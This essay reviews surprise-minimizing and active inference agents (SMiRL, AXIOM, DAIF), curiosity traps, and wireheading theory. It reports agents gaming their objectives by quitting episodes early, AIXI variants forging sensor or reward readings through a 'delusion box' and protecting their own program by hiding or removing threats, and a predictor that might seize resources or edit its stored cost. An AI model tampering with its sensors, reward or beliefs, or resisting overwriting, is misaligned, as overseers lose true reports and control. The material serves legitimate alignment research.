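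A reward maximizer with ln C as its reward makes the same mistake. It expects −1.204 in the dark and −2.488 in the light, so it also stays in the dark. The designer must therefore specify preferences as carefully as a reward, and the familiar problems with reward specification, including sensor tampering, still apply. One advantage of preferences is that they must add up to 1, so the designer can't raise the preference for one outcome without lowering it for others, but this constraint doesn't determine what the values should be.

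### The noisy television

Reinforcement learning researchers have met the opposite failure. When rewards are rare, they often add an artificial reward for curiosity. In an early version from 1991, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, this reward was the agent's own prediction error, which is roughly the surprise minimizer's objective with the sign reversed. In the two-room example, the agent would receive 0 in the dark room and 0.693 in the lit room, so it would leave the dark room. But if a third room had a television that showed one of a hundred pictures at random at every step, the agent would receive ln 100 = 4.605 each time and would watch it forever.

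*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains why the agent keeps watching the television even as it learns more. Even a perfect model cannot predict a random picture, so the expected reward never falls below the entropy of what happens next, and the agent seeks out whatever is most random. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking, because the designer used prediction error as a proxy for learning something useful, and the television produces prediction error without teaching the agent anything useful.

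In the 2018 study, agents rewarded only for prediction error learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. They succeeded partly because game designers place new sights along the path to success. When the researchers added a noisy television to a maze that contained a reward, learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to collect the reward consistently.

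*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a starker result in a 30-by-30 grid. Squares in one half always look the same, while those in the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, nearly the same as the error of the best possible guess about the noise (about 7.07).

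*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several remedies. One has the agent ignore whatever it cannot affect, which works for an ordinary television but fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. Another has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network for each state instead of predicting what happens next. The oldest remedy, also from 1991, rewards the agent for reducing its error rather than for the error itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this remedy, partly because people seem to monitor their own learning progress, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

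Information gain offers an active inference agent some of the same protection. When preferences are defined over observations, expected free energy gives random flicker no bonus if the agent's model treats the flicker as noise. But if each picture shows the result of a new coin toss, and the model includes the tosses as hidden states, the bonus never runs out. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a similar trap for one alternative curiosity reward. An agent with this reward ignores a television with a few preset pictures but may never leave one that endlessly shows new ones. An agent can escape this trap only if its preferences outweigh its interest in the next picture.

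## Experiments with trained agents

Some agents trained to minimize surprise avoid these traps and learn to survive at Tetris or dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom without any reward for doing so, while others learn to stand still. The environment explains much of the difference, because acting does little to reduce surprise unless doing nothing leads to disorder.

### How SMiRL learns

The SMiRL agent of Berseth and colleagues has two parts: a density model that estimates how probable each state is, and a policy that chooses actions. In the basic version, the agent begins each episode with a fresh record of the states it has seen. It then repeats four steps:

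1. The policy chooses an action, based on the current state, the density model's parameters and the number of steps so far.
2. The environment moves to a new state.
3. The agent computes its reward, the logarithm of the probability that the density model gives to the new state.
4. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the density model.

After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

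In Tetris, pieces fall onto a board and the player clears them by completing rows. Berseth and colleagues used a small board of 40 cells, and their density model stores one number per cell, the share of the episode's states in which a block occupied it. If a cell has been full in one state out of ten, it contributes ln 0.9 = −0.105 to the reward if it is empty in the next state and ln 0.1 = −2.303 if it is full. If it is full, the share rises to 2 in 11, so staying full for another step contributes ln(2/11) = −1.705.

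The agent can therefore increase its reward by returning to familiar states, or by staying in a new state until it becomes familiar. Including the density model's parameters in the policy's input lets the agent plan for new states becoming familiar. It also makes the reward a fixed function of that input, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume. The agent's expected total surprise is an upper bound on the total entropy of the states it visits, and the two are equal if the density model is accurate.

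SMiRL is reinforcement learning in which the agent computes its own reward, whereas Sutton and Barto place the reward computation in the environment. The designer chooses the reward formula and the features that the density model covers, but doesn't specify a goal state. Berseth and colleagues note that the choice of features strongly influences the agent's behavior. For example, an agent whose model leaves out sound isn't rewarded for avoiding noise.

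### Environments that drift into disorder

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep producing new states even when the agent does nothing purposeful. They measure this by comparing the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, by a novelty seeker and by an untrained agent that acts at random. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
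|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom (Take Cover) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A strongly negative sum means that the game produces plenty of disorder by itself and that a skilled agent can reduce it. In Tetris, pieces pile up whatever the player does, so an agent that seeks novelty can add little disorder. In Berzerk, SMiRL's states are hardly more orderly than the random agent's. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason, and they chose unstable environments for their main tests. The results therefore show what surprise minimization can achieve in favorable conditions.

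Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two novelty seekers and with an "oracle" trained on the task's true reward. They repeated the training with six random seeds for Tetris and Doom and 12 for the simulated robots. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris without losing, on par with an oracle that received −1 for each loss and zero otherwise. They suggest that SMiRL's reward may be more helpful than the oracle's because it gives feedback at every step. The novelty seekers made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge enemies' fireballs, while the novelty seekers again got worse with training.

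The robot was a two-dimensional humanoid that had to stay upright while sliding toward a cliff, riding a treadmill that moved backward, or standing on a pedestal as boxes were thrown at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three settings, whereas the novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. Most of these scores appear only as learning curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than how much they differ.

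SMiRL sometimes needed a novelty bonus to learn good behavior. On the treadmill, it learned a good walking gait only with such a bonus. In the game Haunted House, enemies chase the agent, and it must go through doors that move between episodes to reach a safe room. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode and much less later. Seth and colleagues predicted this long-run behavior, but the agent needed a separate incentive to discover the safe room.

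### Quitting early

The successes in Tetris and Doom also depended on preventing the agent from benefiting by ending episodes early. In Doom, SMiRL learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because the next one would begin in a similar state. Berseth and colleagues stopped this by making the agent invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower and losing. Every reward in Tetris is zero or negative, so a short episode also limits the total negative reward. They changed the rules so that losing reset the board but didn't end the episode or erase its record of past states. The agent then had to learn to clear rows.

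In these games, surprise minimization therefore led to survival only after the designers had ruled out an easier way to avoid surprise. The humanoid results on the cliff and the pedestal depend less on such design choices. SMiRL still reduced falls in those tasks when episodes had a fixed length, although the treadmill task became harder to learn.

### Adding examples and task rewards

A designer can give SMiRL a goal by putting chosen states into its record before the episode begins. Berseth and colleagues started the record with a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the pattern. This is the closest SMiRL comes to having prior preferences, but the agent keeps adding its own experience to the record, so ten example states make up only a tenth of it after 90 steps. In an active inference agent, the prior preferences (C) normally stay the same.

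SMiRL's reward can also supplement a task reward. Berseth and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk using the sum of the two rewards, scaled to similar sizes. The humanoid learned substantially faster and fell less often than with the task reward alone. Starting the record with eight examples of walking improved the results further. Surprise minimization helps here because falling is both unusual and undesirable. Adding SMiRL's reward could slow learning in a task that requires unusual states.

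### Catching butterflies and standing still

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues built two simple grid worlds to show how much the environment matters (*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). One is a maze with a goal, where only the agent moves. In the other, the agent can catch butterflies that fly around at random. They trained a surprise minimizer with SMiRL's reward and a surprise maximizer with the same reward, but with its sign reversed. Neither agent was rewarded for reaching the goal or catching butterflies. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and used five random seeds.

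In the maze, the agent trained to minimize surprise learned to stand still, an example of the dark-room problem, while the agent trained to maximize surprise learned to find the goal. In the butterfly task, the surprise minimizer learned the useful behavior of catching the butterflies, while the maximizer avoided them.

The minimizer caught butterflies because each one was a source of disorder. Suppose a single butterfly wanders evenly over a grid of 100 cells. The density model gives each cell a 1% chance of containing it, and the average surprise is

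100 × (−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99) = 5.60 nats per step.

After the agent catches the butterfly, those cells are always empty, and this surprise falls toward zero as the model adjusts. The same incentive would apply to anything else that moves unpredictably, including people.

### Choosing between order and novelty

Since neither objective worked in both worlds, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between them. Before training, they measure the entropy H(random) of the states that a random agent visits. At the start of each episode, the adaptive agent decides whether to minimize or maximize surprise, and at the end it scores the decision by

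f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

Hugessen and colleagues treat a large departure from a random agent's entropy as a sign of control, because a random agent cannot respond to what it observes. The score is the size of the departure divided by the random agent's entropy. If the random agent's entropy is 50 and the trained agent can bring entropy down to 45 or up to 80, minimizing surprise scores 0.1 and maximizing it scores 0.6, so the agent comes to favor maximizing. It chooses between the two with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The bandit adds a bonus to the average score of options it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total.

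The adaptive agent learned to maximize surprise in the maze and consistently found the goal. In Tetris it learned to minimize surprise and regularly survived to the 200-step limit. In a large field with few butterflies, it caught more than half of them.

In a small field, however, the agent learned to avoid the butterflies. Even the random agent caught most of them there, and minimizing surprise changed the entropy about as much as maximizing it. Hugessen and colleagues also varied the number of butterflies in the large field. The agent avoided them when there were very many, caught nearly all of them when there were very few, and switched between the two behaviors at intermediate numbers. Some of these results do not fit their conclusion that the agent earned high task rewards in all the purpose-built worlds. The bandit finds the direction in which the agent can change its surroundings most,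 which can be the opposite of what the designer wants.

They also tested the adaptive agent on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not designed for the purpose. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and it came close in Breakout. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, controlling entropy was a poor proxy for scoring well, since an agent trained on the true reward visited states with about the same entropy as a random agent did. On the original Atari version of Freeway, where the agents learned from images, the surprise minimizer scored zero. The adaptive agent did slightly better than the surprise maximizer but worse than the agent trained on the true reward.

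*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) combines the two objectives in a game between two policies that take turns acting. The Control policy tries to minimize surprise, and the Explore policy earns reward for the surprise that Control then experiences. Explore therefore looks for situations that Control will find hard to make predictable, which prevents Control from simply staying in a dark room. Fickinger and colleagues found it helpful to count surprise only in the second half of Control's turn. With that rule, a noisy television would earn Explore little reward if Control had time to walk away from it. Hugessen and colleagues object that this kind of competition can make training unstable, and that the turns have a fixed length regardless of the environment.

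*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends surprise minimization to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The agent infers the hidden state from images and tries to reduce the entropy of the states it believes it visits. When an object moves out of view, this entropy rises, so the agent has a reason to look for the object as well as to control it. Without external reward, the agents learned to find and control moving objects. The incentive to look for objects brings surprise minimization closer to active inference, whose objective includes an information-gain term.

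### Active inference on reinforcement learning tasks

A SMiRL agent has no prior preferences, so its results are weak evidence about agents that have them. Sajid and colleagues made an early comparison of active inference with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and with a Bayesian reinforcement learner. They used FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The active inference agents explored even when they preferred no outcome to any other. Tschantz and colleagues tested continuous control tasks, including a car that has to rock its way up a hill and a simulated running cheetah. They used the free energy of the expected future as the objective and reported good results on tasks with frequent, rare and no rewards. FrozenLake has few enough states for a program to list them all, but the control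 tasks required neural networks to learn the world model.

A larger test came from VERSES, a company that develops active inference, and researchers at several universities. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games from images without neural networks. The agent divides each image into objects and describes how they move with a growing collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns a model of what happens when two objects come close to each other. Every 500 frames, it merges parts of this interaction model that are similar enough, so that it can apply what it learned in one place to another.

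To plan, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring one. The score of a sequence is its predicted reward, with later rewards discounted, plus 0.1 times its information gain. In practice, AXIOM is a reward maximizer with a curiosity bonus, although Heins and colleagues derive the score from expected free energy.

The AXIOM paper reports tests on ten games created for the study, each played for 10,000 steps with ten random seeds. The baselines were BBF, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one with neural networks. Both are strong at learning from little experience. The table gives the average total reward for each agent, including AXIOM without its information bonus.

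| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

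AXIOM has a higher average than both baselines in six games and ties with the better one in two. It trails both baselines in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it does at least as well in every game. Its advantage is very large in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen. When Heins and colleagues gave the baselines 100,000 steps on these two games, BBF reached the level AXIOM had reached in Hunt, but neither baseline did so in Gold.

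The information bonus doesn't explain this success, since AXIOM's average was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that a collision is informative at first, so an agent with the bonus repeats it even when it loses a point by doing so. In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without the bonus stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions. It lost only 7 points, the best result in the table for that game. Maximizing reward had led to the kind of inactivity that the dark-room problem attributes to minimizing prediction error. Merging similar parts mattered much more than the bonus. Without merging, the average fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

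The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, which Heins and colleagues built in by hand. They contain single-colored shapes that move smoothly and interact only occasionally. AXIOM also received full-size images, while the baselines received smaller ones, following their published settings. Heins and colleagues have not yet applied AXIOM to Atari or Minecraft. AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, and took about half an hour to learn one game on a single graphics processor.

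### The 2026 results

*Distributional Active Inference*, by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, reports tests on more demanding control problems. According to the paper, active inference had previously brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, and most attempts had rederived familiar exploration bonuses. Its method, DAIF, builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns and not only the average. DAIF adds a compressed internal representation that groups similar situations, and the agent can benefit from this grouping without learning a model that predicts the next state.

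A grid-world test shows when this should help. The agent sees a position in two dimensions, but only one combination of the two coordinates affects what happens. As the distance to the goal grew, a model-based learner and an ordinary distributional learner failed, while DAIF continued to reach it. When the world could not be simplified this way, DAIF did about as well as the ordinary distributional learner.

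The main tests cover 19 control tasks: seven with soft robots, seven with simulated bodies such as a running dog, and five in which the agent sees only images. Each task was run ten times, or five times for those with images, and the methods were ranked within each run. One baseline, DTD3, is DAIF without the active inference component, which makes it the fairest comparison. DAIF's average rank for final performance was 1.6 on the soft robots, against 2.0 for DTD3, and 1.5 on the simulated bodies, against 2.6. On the tasks with images, DAIF averaged 2.0 and the best of the four baselines averaged 2.8. Ranks reflect how often a method did better, but not by how much. DAIF took about 12% more computing time than comparable distributional methods.

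DAIF is further from standard active inference than its name suggests. It turns the return into a preference over whole futures, so in effect it maximizes expected return. According to the paper, DAIF has no explicit expected free energy and no separate information-gain term. Its results are good evidence that ideas from active inference can improve a reward maximizer. Like the AXIOM results, they measure how well an agent learns to earn reward. Neither study uses agents with soft preferences such as 70/30, so neither tests the case where the two objectives differ.

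There is also no agreed test for such differences. *JAXbounce* (October 2026) attributes the lack of research on active inference with continuous states mainly to the absence of a common benchmark. Existing control benchmarks work well for reinforcement learning but don't directly test exploration for information, planning under uncertainty or behavior based on preferences. To test these, the paper offers a game similar to Pong in which researchers can vary the noise, the planning horizon and the path of the ball. The game is a much simpler problem than making a dog with dozens of joints run, which shows how far standard active inference still has to scale.

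## Wireheading

None of these agents could tamper with its own sensors. An agent with that ability may satisfy its objective by changing only its sensors, which is called wireheading. The name comes from 1954 experiments in which rats neglected to eat while they stimulated the pleasure centers of their brains through a wire. Discussions of wireheading usually concern reward maximizers, but Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), also analyze an agent that only tries to predict its observations correctly. They argue that this agent also wireheads, blinding itself in the process.

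### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the world produces an observation, the box runs a program on it, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes the program as part of its action. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent could control its sensor readings, such as rewiring a camera or holding a photograph in front of it.

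They consider four agents, all of them variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. The four differ in what they value:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximizes the total over a fixed number of steps.
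- The goal-seeking agent earns 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time.

Statement 1 of the paper is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. By setting the box to report a reward of 1, it can expect at least P. Otherwise it gets r if there is a box and at most 1 if there is none, so at most Pr + (1 − P). It therefore uses the box once

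P > Pr + 1 − P, which means P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent with r = 0.5 uses the box by the time P passes 0.667, and one with r = 0.9 does so by the time P passes 0.909. These thresholds are upper bounds, because they assume the agent would get a perfect reward in any world without a box. If it expects only r there too, it tampers once P exceeds r, so the thresholds drop to 0.5 and 0.9. A higher average reward from honest work delays the tampering, but no average below 1 prevents it, since the agent can explore until it is nearly certain that the box exists.

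The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a lower value of P (Statement 2). If the box can display the required observations in two steps, while reaching the goal without it takes ten, then using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻² and reaching the goal without it is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

The argument for the prediction-seeking agent (Statement 3) is based on how many mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments by weight, so the agent makes about −log₂ ρ mistakes before it settles on an environment, or a class of them, with prior weight ρ. If all worlds with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, and the actual world has a weight of one in a million, the agent makes about 4 mistakes before it learns that it has a box, and would make about 20 before it learned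 how its world works. Once it believes it has a box, it makes the box print a predictable sequence and never has to learn how the rest of its world works.

The same numbers imply that an ideal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently (Statement 4). The agent seeks to rule out environments, but nothing the box prints can rule out the worlds that contain such a box. The box's output therefore cannot bring the remaining weight below 1/16, while genuine observations can bring it down toward one in a million.

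The reinforcement-learning agent has to forge only its reward, so it can keep observing the world with its reasoning intact. The prediction-seeker has to replace everything it observes with something it can foresee, because any genuine observation could contradict its predictions. In effect, it creates its own dark room. The goal-seeker must also overwrite its observations, since they are its only evidence of success. Ring and Orseau think that this self-blinding resembles human drug use more closely than the reward agent's behavior does.

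Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments for the first three statements look formal but are not complete proofs. Statement 4 applies only to an agent that already knows its true environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behavior, but they do not prove it.

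### When agents can be destroyed

So far, nothing can harm the agents. Ring and Orseau now place each agent's program inside the environment, where events can overwrite it, and add a fifth agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged.

In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent becomes equivalent to this survival agent (Statement 6). Its program can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to report zero reward. The box reports 1 while the original program is intact, so the agent's reward is 1 exactly when it survives, and the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically. Since the box takes care of its reward, the agent only has to protect its program, and it can still anticipate threats.

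A prediction-seeker also has reason to protect its program. In a similar simplified case, the simpleton lets real observations through, which would cause a long run of prediction errors. But the agent can only watch for danger by letting real observations in, and these cause errors too. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent may find the box appealing anyway. A goal-seeker might find a safe place before turning on the box. Ring and Orseau say it could do this by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. If the goal is easier to reach without the box, the agent may not use it.

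The knowledge-seeking agent must stay intact to keep learning, but it gets no utility from staying intact in itself (Statement 7). Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Using one would solve the problem of self-delusion, but its utility doesn't refer to anything people want done. Hibbard objects that the agent is too specialized and looks for a remedy that works for agents with other purposes.

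### A moisture sensor in a glass of water

An active inference agent combines features of several of these agents, because it has preferences and values information. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) points out that if a person reaches for a cup to fulfil the prediction of seeing one, a picture of a cup should do just as well, yet people are not satisfied with pictures. Kulveit suggests that evolution attached fixed expectations to signals from inside the body, such as its temperature. However, an agent can forge these signals too.

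A small example shows when an agent that minimizes expected free energy would wirehead. A robot looks after a potted plant and has a soil sensor that reads "wet" or "dry". If the robot waters the soil, the soil ends up wet with probability 0.8, and the sensor reads it accurately. The robot can also put the sensor in a glass of water, which guarantees a reading of "wet" but leaves the soil dry. The table gives the expected free energy of each plan, where lower is better.

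| Prior preferences | Water the soil | Sensor in the glass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings: 0.90 for "wet" | 0.044 | 0.105 | Water |
| Readings: 0.99 for "wet" | 0.429 | 0.010 | Glass |
| Soil: 0.99 for wet, model includes the glass | 0.429 | 4.605 | Water |
| Soil: 0.99 for wet, model omits the glass | 0.429 | 0.010 | Glass |

If the robot has strong preferences over sensor readings, it tampers with its sensor by moving it to the glass, because this produces the preferred reading more reliably than watering the soil does. A robot with preferences over the state of the soil waters it instead, provided its model distinguishes a sensor in the soil from a sensor in the glass. Without this distinction, the robot treats every reading as evidence about the soil. It then predicts that moving the sensor will make the soil wet, moves it, and believes it has succeeded.

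Under the rule that Torresan and colleagues follow, a robot that has to infer the soil's condition from a sensor would be given preferences over the sensor's readings. False readings can also mislead such a robot.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard proposes the equivalent of the third row for agents that maximize utility. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and computes utility from the state of that model. Since the designer doesn't know in advance what the model will look like, they supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find what it refers to. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, where viewers use false images to update their picture of the story but not their picture of the real world.

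Two examples support the proposal. In the first, the agent earns utility by predicting a variable that it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. An agent that watches the variable can be right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps forging its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. In the second example, the agent has to infer a hidden variable from its observations. Random changes on 1% of steps make old observations steadily less useful, so the agent again doesn't tamper with its sensors.

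Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep sensors accurate also depends on uncertainty. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it has no reason to protect its sensors, though it also gains nothing by falsifying their readings. Both examples also make knowledge useful by construction, since the agent's whole task is to predict something. The designer's description may also match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing.

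Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that agents avoid wireheading if their utility depends on the state of the world. A chess agent whose utility depends on the board will try to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one that maximizes reward will make its sensors report wins. But they point out that someone has to define the utility in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. This is easy for chess and hard for "make humans happy", especially if the representation is inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. Preferences over hidden states in active inference have the same problem.

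Everitt and Hutter's alternative is an agent that learns its utility function from rewards, with one restriction: it may take an action only if the probability it gives to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. For example, a chess agent that doesn't yet know which positions count as wins might give a win, a loss and a draw a probability of 1/3 each. If it rigged its sensor, it would expect to observe a win with near certainty. These probabilities don't match, so the rule forbids the action even though no one listed sensor-rigging as forbidden. They prove that, in a setting with one action and one reward, the restricted agent has no incentive to wirehead. They leave open how to design an agent whose two sets of probabilities reliably match whenever its sensors are accurate.

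When an agent computes utility from its beliefs, its own model also becomes a target for tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds that the incentive depends on whether the agent considers that its objective may change. If it does, it may have a reason to preserve its current predictive model, even though further training could improve it. If it ignores such changes, it has no incentive to influence its future model. Both findings assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private to the agent.

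### Whether curiosity prevents tampering

In the first row of the table, the robot waters the soil even though its preferences concern only the readings. It would choose the glass on preferences alone, because the glass has the lower score, 0.105 against 0.545 for watering. But watering has an uncertain result, so the next reading gives 0.500 nats of information about the soil, which reduces watering's score to 0.044. A reading from the glass gives no information about the soil. A reward maximizer with ln C as its reward and no bonus for information would choose the glass in both of the first two rows.

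The information term therefore gives the robot some of the knowledge-seeker's protection against wireheading. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy, meaning observations they cannot predict, from agents that seek expected information gain. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is the first type. The second type uses the same measure as the information term in expected free energy, but applies it to whole environments and not just to the current hidden state.

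A knowledge-seeker pursues only knowledge, whereas an active inference agent weighs knowledge against its preferences. The plant robot switches to the glass once C gives "wet" a probability above about 0.92. Hard preferences make active inference agents pursue their goals reliably, but they therefore also weaken this protection. The protection also disappears when there is nothing left to learn. If watering always worked, the robot would learn nothing from the reading, both plans would have the same score, and even the smallest penalty for carrying water would make the robot choose the glass.

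If the preferences are over the soil, the agent minimizes risk plus ambiguity, and the ambiguity term can favor tampering. When the sensor misreads the soil one time in ten, for example, a soil reading has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats. A reading from the glass is always "wet", so it has zero ambiguity, even though it reveals nothing about the soil. A robot that has finished watering could therefore lower its score by moving the sensor to the glass, which would remove the ambiguity and leave the soil just as wet.

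A planner that anticipates how it will react to later readings might still leave the sensor in the soil, because an accurate reading would show whether the soil needs more water. Hibbard expects sensors to stay accurate for this reason. The standard active inference planner scores fixed lists of moves, so this reason is less likely to apply to it.

### Lower error through self-deception

An agent can also try to reduce its prediction error by changing its beliefs instead of its observations. If the model stays fixed, a wrong belief only raises free energy, as it did for the doctor who misread a medical test. But self-deception can lower free energy if the agent can also revise how much it trusts its senses.

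The simplified thermostat agent, which senses a temperature of 20 and expects 4, shows how. With both variances at 1, it can lower its total to 64 without moving. The full Gaussian formula also adds half the logarithm of each variance, as a charge for vagueness. If the agent is free to raise its sensor's variance to 256, it can go on believing that the temperature is 4 at a cost of

½(16²/256 + ln 256) = 3.27

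The agent in effect treats its thermometer as broken. Moving to a spot where the temperature is 4 would bring the total free energy to zero, so action is still the better solution. But an agent that cannot move can remove about 95% of its remaining free energy by discounting the thermometer's readings. A designer can prevent this by holding the sensor's variance constant, though the agent then cannot learn when its thermometer has actually failed.

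Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that theories with only one kind of prediction need something similar for every movement, because the prediction that moves a hand has to outweigh the evidence from the senses. In these theories, more confidence in a prediction means less confidence in the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people monitor their movements and correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway.

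*Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) repeats the objection. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) build on the reply that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call "first priors". This may explain which predictions motivate action, but the brain still cannot use a prediction it shields from evidence to locate the hand. Planners that separate forecasts from prior preferences do not have this problem.

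They would have a different one if their preferences covered their own beliefs. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose this extension as a model of human motivated reasoning. Their agent chooses the belief q that maximizes

utility of holding q + α × accuracy − λ × KL[q‖p]

where p is its earlier belief, α is the weight it gives to explaining the evidence and λ is the cost of changing its mind. If every belief has the same utility and both weights are 1, maximizing this is the same as minimizing ordinary variational free energy. Otherwise the agent can talk itself into things. Take an agent that gives some state a probability of 30% and whose utility equals its confidence in that state. If it receives evidence that says nothing either way, its belief rises to 54% when λ is 1, and to 32% when λ is 10.

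In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents with opposite wishes started from the same belief and saw the same evidence, but ended with very different beliefs when α or λ was low. Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested the model on people. The model shows that an agent can wirehead without a delusion box if its objective includes its beliefs about its own success.

### Distributed and homeostatic objectives

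In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) grants that predictive systems are also at risk of wireheading. A capable system trained to predict its next input might take control of resources to make its inputs easy to predict, or edit the memory that stores its cost function's value. Kiefer then considers the possibility that an objective spread over many parts of a system would be harder to tamper with than a single reward.

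Two features could help. A homeostatic objective keeps certain variables near target values, whereas many reward functions have no upper limit. Kiefer suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" would be less threatening than a paperclip maximizer. An agent also has a reason to avoid self-destructive ways of pursuing its objective if it expects its own breakdown to push those variables far from their targets.

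Second, the objective can be distributed. In predictive coding and related methods, each unit reduces its own error using local information, and the total does not have to be stored in any single memory location. Kiefer concludes that such an objective should be "at least marginally harder" to hack than a single number.

Kiefer then calls this line of thought a digression, because the form of the objective isn't the main problem. Whether a digital agent has one cost or thousands, a fixed program determines how the costs affect its behavior, and the agent has no motive to change that program. Any decision to modify itself would still follow from its current objective. Hibbard proves a related result, that an agent will not rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that the environment can neither read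 nor change.

Living things, by contrast, can revise their own drives. Kiefer attributes this to physical randomness. Digital computers suppress this randomness, but in organisms it shapes both beliefs and desires. On this view, only an agent whose thinking is inseparable from the physics of its hardware would have real motivation, and its tendency toward variety would generally keep it from short-sighted reward hacking. Kiefer argues from physics and philosophy, and reports no experiment comparing how the two kinds of system respond to a chance to tamper.

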